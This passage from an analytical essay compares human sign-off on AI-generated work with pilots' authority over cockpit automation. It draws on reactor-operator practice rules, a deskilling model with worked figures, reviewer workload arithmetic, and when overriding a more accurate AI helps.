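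The two sides agree on most of the rules. Ong and colleagues also keep the human accountable and want clinicians to understand the system and practise without it. But they describe clinicians and AI as "interdependent partners", the kind of language that worries the FAA.

### Testing the precedent

KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026), an opinion piece on a website for doctors, rejects the whole comparison. It argues that aviation automation works within a bounded and standardised system, while the hardest medical problems are ambiguous and people may disagree even about the goal. This objection is good when a doctor and patient are choosing between treatments, but much weaker when the question is whether a scan shows a bleed.

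The comparison therefore has to be made one condition at a time. Eight things support the pilot's authority over the automation:

| Condition in the cockpit | Does AI sign-off have it? |
|---|---|
| Certified, predictable machine behaviour | Rarely; it could for narrow tasks |
| Independent instruments | Yes for some work, such as legal citations; no where checking means redoing the job |
| A working override | Yes, until somebody sends or acts on the draft |
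| Time to act | It could; the employer sets the workload |
| A licence for the specific system | Generally not; it could |
| Recent practice | Seldom; it could |
| Independent investigation of failures | Seldom; it could, for failures that come to light |
| The pilot's own life at stake | No, and it cannot |

**Predictable behaviour.** Ong and colleagues point out that pilots may use an automatic landing system only within set limits on crosswind and other conditions. A doctor who consults a general chatbot has no comparable list of questions the chatbot can safely answer. According to the FAA, a deeper problem is that its usual methods rely on designers being able to explain every aspect of a design, which is hard for a system that learned its task from data.

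The agency distinguishes AI that stays fixed in service from AI that continues to learn, and wants separate methods for assuring each. A hospital could similarly fix the version of an AI system, test it on the hospital's own scans and use it only for the types of scan it had tested. This would not work for an assistant that accepts any question. Even certified aircraft systems have surprised their crews, so testing would reduce surprises but not eliminate them.

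A pilot who doubts one altimeter can check it against an independent one. A lawyer can look up a case in a database and a radiologist can look at the scan, so they are at least as well placed as the pilot to check what they sign. Checking is harder when the only evidence is as long as the task itself. To check a summary of a 400-page file properly, a reviewer has to read the file. Using a second AI system would save time, but Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Both checks could then repeat the same error, like two speed displays connected to one blocked probe.

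**Override and time.** Refusing to sign is simple, and no system works against the refusal as MCAS worked against the pilots. Like a pilot, the signatory must first recognise the problem and, as Gaube and colleagues note, have the control to change it. The signatory loses that control if an AI agent sends the email or alters the record before anyone approves it, and has less of it if an employer penalises refusals. But most drafts can wait, so signatories seldom face anything as sudden as the two-second pitch-down on Qantas 72.

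**A licence for the system.** Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft. A reactor operator's licence covers only the controls it names at a single facility, but a doctor's licence covers the practice of medicine, whichever software the hospital buys. MIT's aeronautics department, AeroAstro, describes a proposal to model doctors' AI training on pilot training. Becoming an airline captain takes about 15 years, including a degree and time as a copilot. Doctors also train for a long time, but they lack instruction on the particular AI tool they use. Employers could add a test for each tool, but it would go out of date whenever the supplier replaced the model.

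According to KevinMD, investigators can usually trace the cause when aircraft automation fails. Firms could make that possible for AI by storing the model version, the input, the draft, the signatory's changes and how long the document was open. An outside body would then need the right to examine these records. Even so, a wrong report can go unnoticed for years, unlike an airliner crash.

Voluntary reports might reveal some of these errors. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the American system for reporting aviation incidents protects pilots from prosecution in most cases if they report their own mistakes. The researchers cited by MIT AeroAstro want to encourage similar reports about unsafe health AI. Sign-off conflicts with such reporting because the person best placed to report an error is often the one who signed off on the work and may be liable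 for the mistake. To get honest reports, a profession would have to give up some of the punishment that is supposed to make a signature meaningful.

A captain shares the passengers' physical risk, and no rule can make a lawyer share a client's risk in the same way. Sharing the risk probably does less to help people notice errors than is often assumed, since the crews in the mode-confusion accidents had every reason to notice and did not. It may matter more when a captain has to refuse a flight that the airline wants to operate. A signatory who refuses a profitable but doubtful report has less to gain personally than that captain does. Professional discipline and lawsuits provide some of the missing motive, but they come late and only after somebody finds the error.

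### The practice rule for reactor operators

Regulators could copy the condition of recent practice most directly, and the rule for American power-reactor operators is a much stricter model than the airlines' rule on landings. Operators must work at least 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter, depending on the length of the shifts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a qualified colleague, including a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers, before resuming the job.

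The shift rule, however, does not guarantee any practice in diagnosing faults. To count as active under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must hold a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, and the plant may run smoothly for the whole quarter. Those shifts still keep the operator familiar with the plant. The annual operating test covers some fault diagnosis, and operators must also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator if necessary.

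A hospital would be mistaken to copy only the hours, because a radiologist could spend 56 hours a quarter approving AI reports without ever interpreting a scan alone. Gan and Gan therefore propose a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below the minimum. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* also recommends that surgeons maintain their competence without AI and have it assessed periodically. The amount of practice needed is unknown and probably differs between reading scans and reviewing code.

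Such tests need to be fairly large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't could distinguish a moderately skilled group from a much better one, but could not detect the skill lost in a single period of their model. To detect that loss, a hospital would have to pool results from several people or wait longer between tests.

### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

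An employer might let skills decline even if it understands the risk and pays for every mistake, as Gan and Gan's model shows. The model describes an organisation whose staff look for one kind of error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working.

The evidence of an error comes from three sources: what people could see without special training, the staff's expertise, and the checker. The model gives each source a score, and the scores add up. If staff wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors they catch is

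Φ(√(B + K + C) − 1.645)

where B is the baseline evidence, K is expertise, C is the checker's contribution, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. With a weak checker, the organisation in the illustration has B = 0.25, K = 5.12 and C = 2.25. The total is 7.62, and the staff catch 86.8 percent of errors. If the checker fails, C falls to zero and they catch 75.0 percent.

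Expertise fades by 15 percent each period unless the organisation renews it through training or by having staff do some routine work without automation, which is slower. The organisation chooses the combination that minimises the expected cost of practice, training and missed errors over time. It knows that the checker will be unavailable 20 percent of the time, usually for long spells.

Suppose the organisation gets a much better checker, with C = 16. Adding a full unit of expertise would then raise detection only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent while the checker works. The same unit would raise detection from 21.5 to about 37 percent when the checker fails, but it usually works. The organisation decides that most of its old expertise is no longer worth the cost and lets K fall to 0.48.

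| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from a real organisation. They also describe the worst case, in which the checker fails after working for a long time. Staff start to rebuild their skills as soon as it fails, so the gap between the checkers has nearly closed ten periods later.

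Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, against 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During failures, it misses 41.3 percent, against 23.0 percent. If its work can safely wait until the checker returns, the average is the figure that matters, and the better checker is clearly preferable. Otherwise, the organisation also needs a minimum standard for failures. Requiring it to be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker would add about 15 percent to its costs.

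Retraining after the failure would come too late to meet such a standard. If new training takes four periods to have any effect and 10 percent of expertise disappears each period, the organisation must start with 1.372 times the expertise it needs, since 1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1. Staff could also flag more work as suspicious during a failure. If they accepted false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the organisation with the best checker would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent.

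In the model, liability helps keep people competent. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that pays for only 30 percent of the harm it causes keeps less than a quarter as much expertise as one that pays for all of it. When the checker fails, the first organisation catches 23 percent of errors and the second catches 50 percent. But the organisation that falls to 21.5 percent already pays for all the harm it causes, so liability alone would not secure a competent fallback.

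The direction of this effect is better supported than its size. Gan and Gan prove in a simpler two-period version that better checkers reduce investment in skill, provided that the checker and human expertise can substitute for each other. A tool that made expert judgment more valuable could have the opposite effect. The model also assumes that staff know when the checker has failed and that they don't defer to it while it works. Both assumptions are optimistic, because a checker can miss a new kind of error without anyone noticing, and people defer to automated aids.

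### Two hundred reports a day

Maintaining skill is of little use if the signatory has no time to apply it. Suppose one person signs 200 AI reports a day. At two minutes each, reading them takes six hours and 40 minutes. At ten minutes each, the signatory could read only 48 in an eight-hour day, so reading all 200 would take five people.

Two of the day's 200 reports are wrong. If the signatory spends two minutes on each report and catches half of the errors, one wrong report a day goes out with a valid signature. Over 220 working days, that is 220 wrong reports a year, even though the signatory has read every one and may be working conscientiously.

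Rejecting more reports can also mean rejecting sound ones. If the signatory wrongly sends back 5 percent of the 198 sound reports, there are about ten unnecessary rejections for every error caught. A signatory who keeps finding that rejected reports were fine will be tempted to reject fewer.

The employer could instead pick 40 reports for a ten-minute review, which takes the same total time, and let the other 160 through unread. Suppose a careful review catches nine errors in ten. If the 40 reports contain 80 percent of the errors, the number of wrong reports getting through falls from one a day to about one every two days. If the selection is no better than chance, the number rises to about 1.6 a day. This approach catches more errors than a quick reading of everything only if those 40 reports contain more than about 56 percent of them. A signature on the other 160 would also no longer mean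 that someone had read them.

### When the AI is more accurate than the signatory

Human sign-off assumes that the person can improve on the AI's answer. In some tasks the AI may already be more accurate than the person, and overriding it can then make the result worse.

In a yes-or-no decision, an override reverses the AI's answer, so it corrects a wrong answer but introduces an error if the AI was right. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, overrides help on balance only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person overrides. The AI's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine whether overrides help, because the person chooses which cases to override.

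Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the signatory would be right in 800, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 230 cases, and the AI is wrong in only 40 of those. A signatory who overrides the AI every time they disagree lowers accuracy from 95 to 80 percent. If the signatory overrides only the 30 clearest cases and the AI is wrong in 20 of them, accuracy rises to 96 percent. The signatory is much less accurate than the AI in both versions, but in the second they have some idea of when to trust their own judgment.

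The threshold for overriding the AI changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a bleed on a scan does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, changing the AI's "no" to "yes" is worthwhile if the AI is wrong in more than 1 in 11 of those cases. Changing "yes" to "no" is worthwhile only if it is wrong in more than 10 in 11. With more than two possible answers, the person also has to choose the right replacement.

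There are three replies in defense of the less accurate signatory. The first is that the person may have independent information. A patient may mention a symptom that never reached the record, or a lawyer may know that the client wants to settle. In Gan and Gan's formula, any independent evidence improves detection if the person combines it properly with the AI's, but the gain can be tiny. When little expertise remains, adding it to the best checker raises detection only from 99.1 to 99.3 percent. Gaube and colleagues consider this kind of joint improvement the most demanding form of oversight, because the person has to correct the AI when it is wrong without overruling it when it is right. They also warn that overseers can introduce new errors.

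The signatory can also decline to decide. A doctor who distrusts both answers can order another scan, and a lawyer can tell the client that the documents don't settle the question. The more-than-half rule applies to reversing an answer, so it doesn't rule out a delay that does little harm and might produce better evidence. For the same reason, the ten unnecessary rejections in the workload example may be tolerable if each leads only to a second reading.

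The third reply is accountability. Sellen and Horvitz concede that a machine may predict or diagnose more accurately, and that human oversight does not always improve results. They still want a person in charge, so that somebody is answerable for consulting the best information and considering the consequences. This is a good reason to name a person whom a patient or client can question. But naming someone does not make the diagnosis more accurate, and if the signatory takes all the blame, the developer has less reason to improve the system.

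Captains share accountability with manufacturers and airlines. Ong and colleagues likewise argue that clinicians cannot bear responsibility alone, and Eye News reports that they want regulation to cover competence and accountability as well as device certification. A hospital that keeps a signatory mainly so that someone is answerable should therefore not also count that person as a safety check unless it has measured how many errors they catch.
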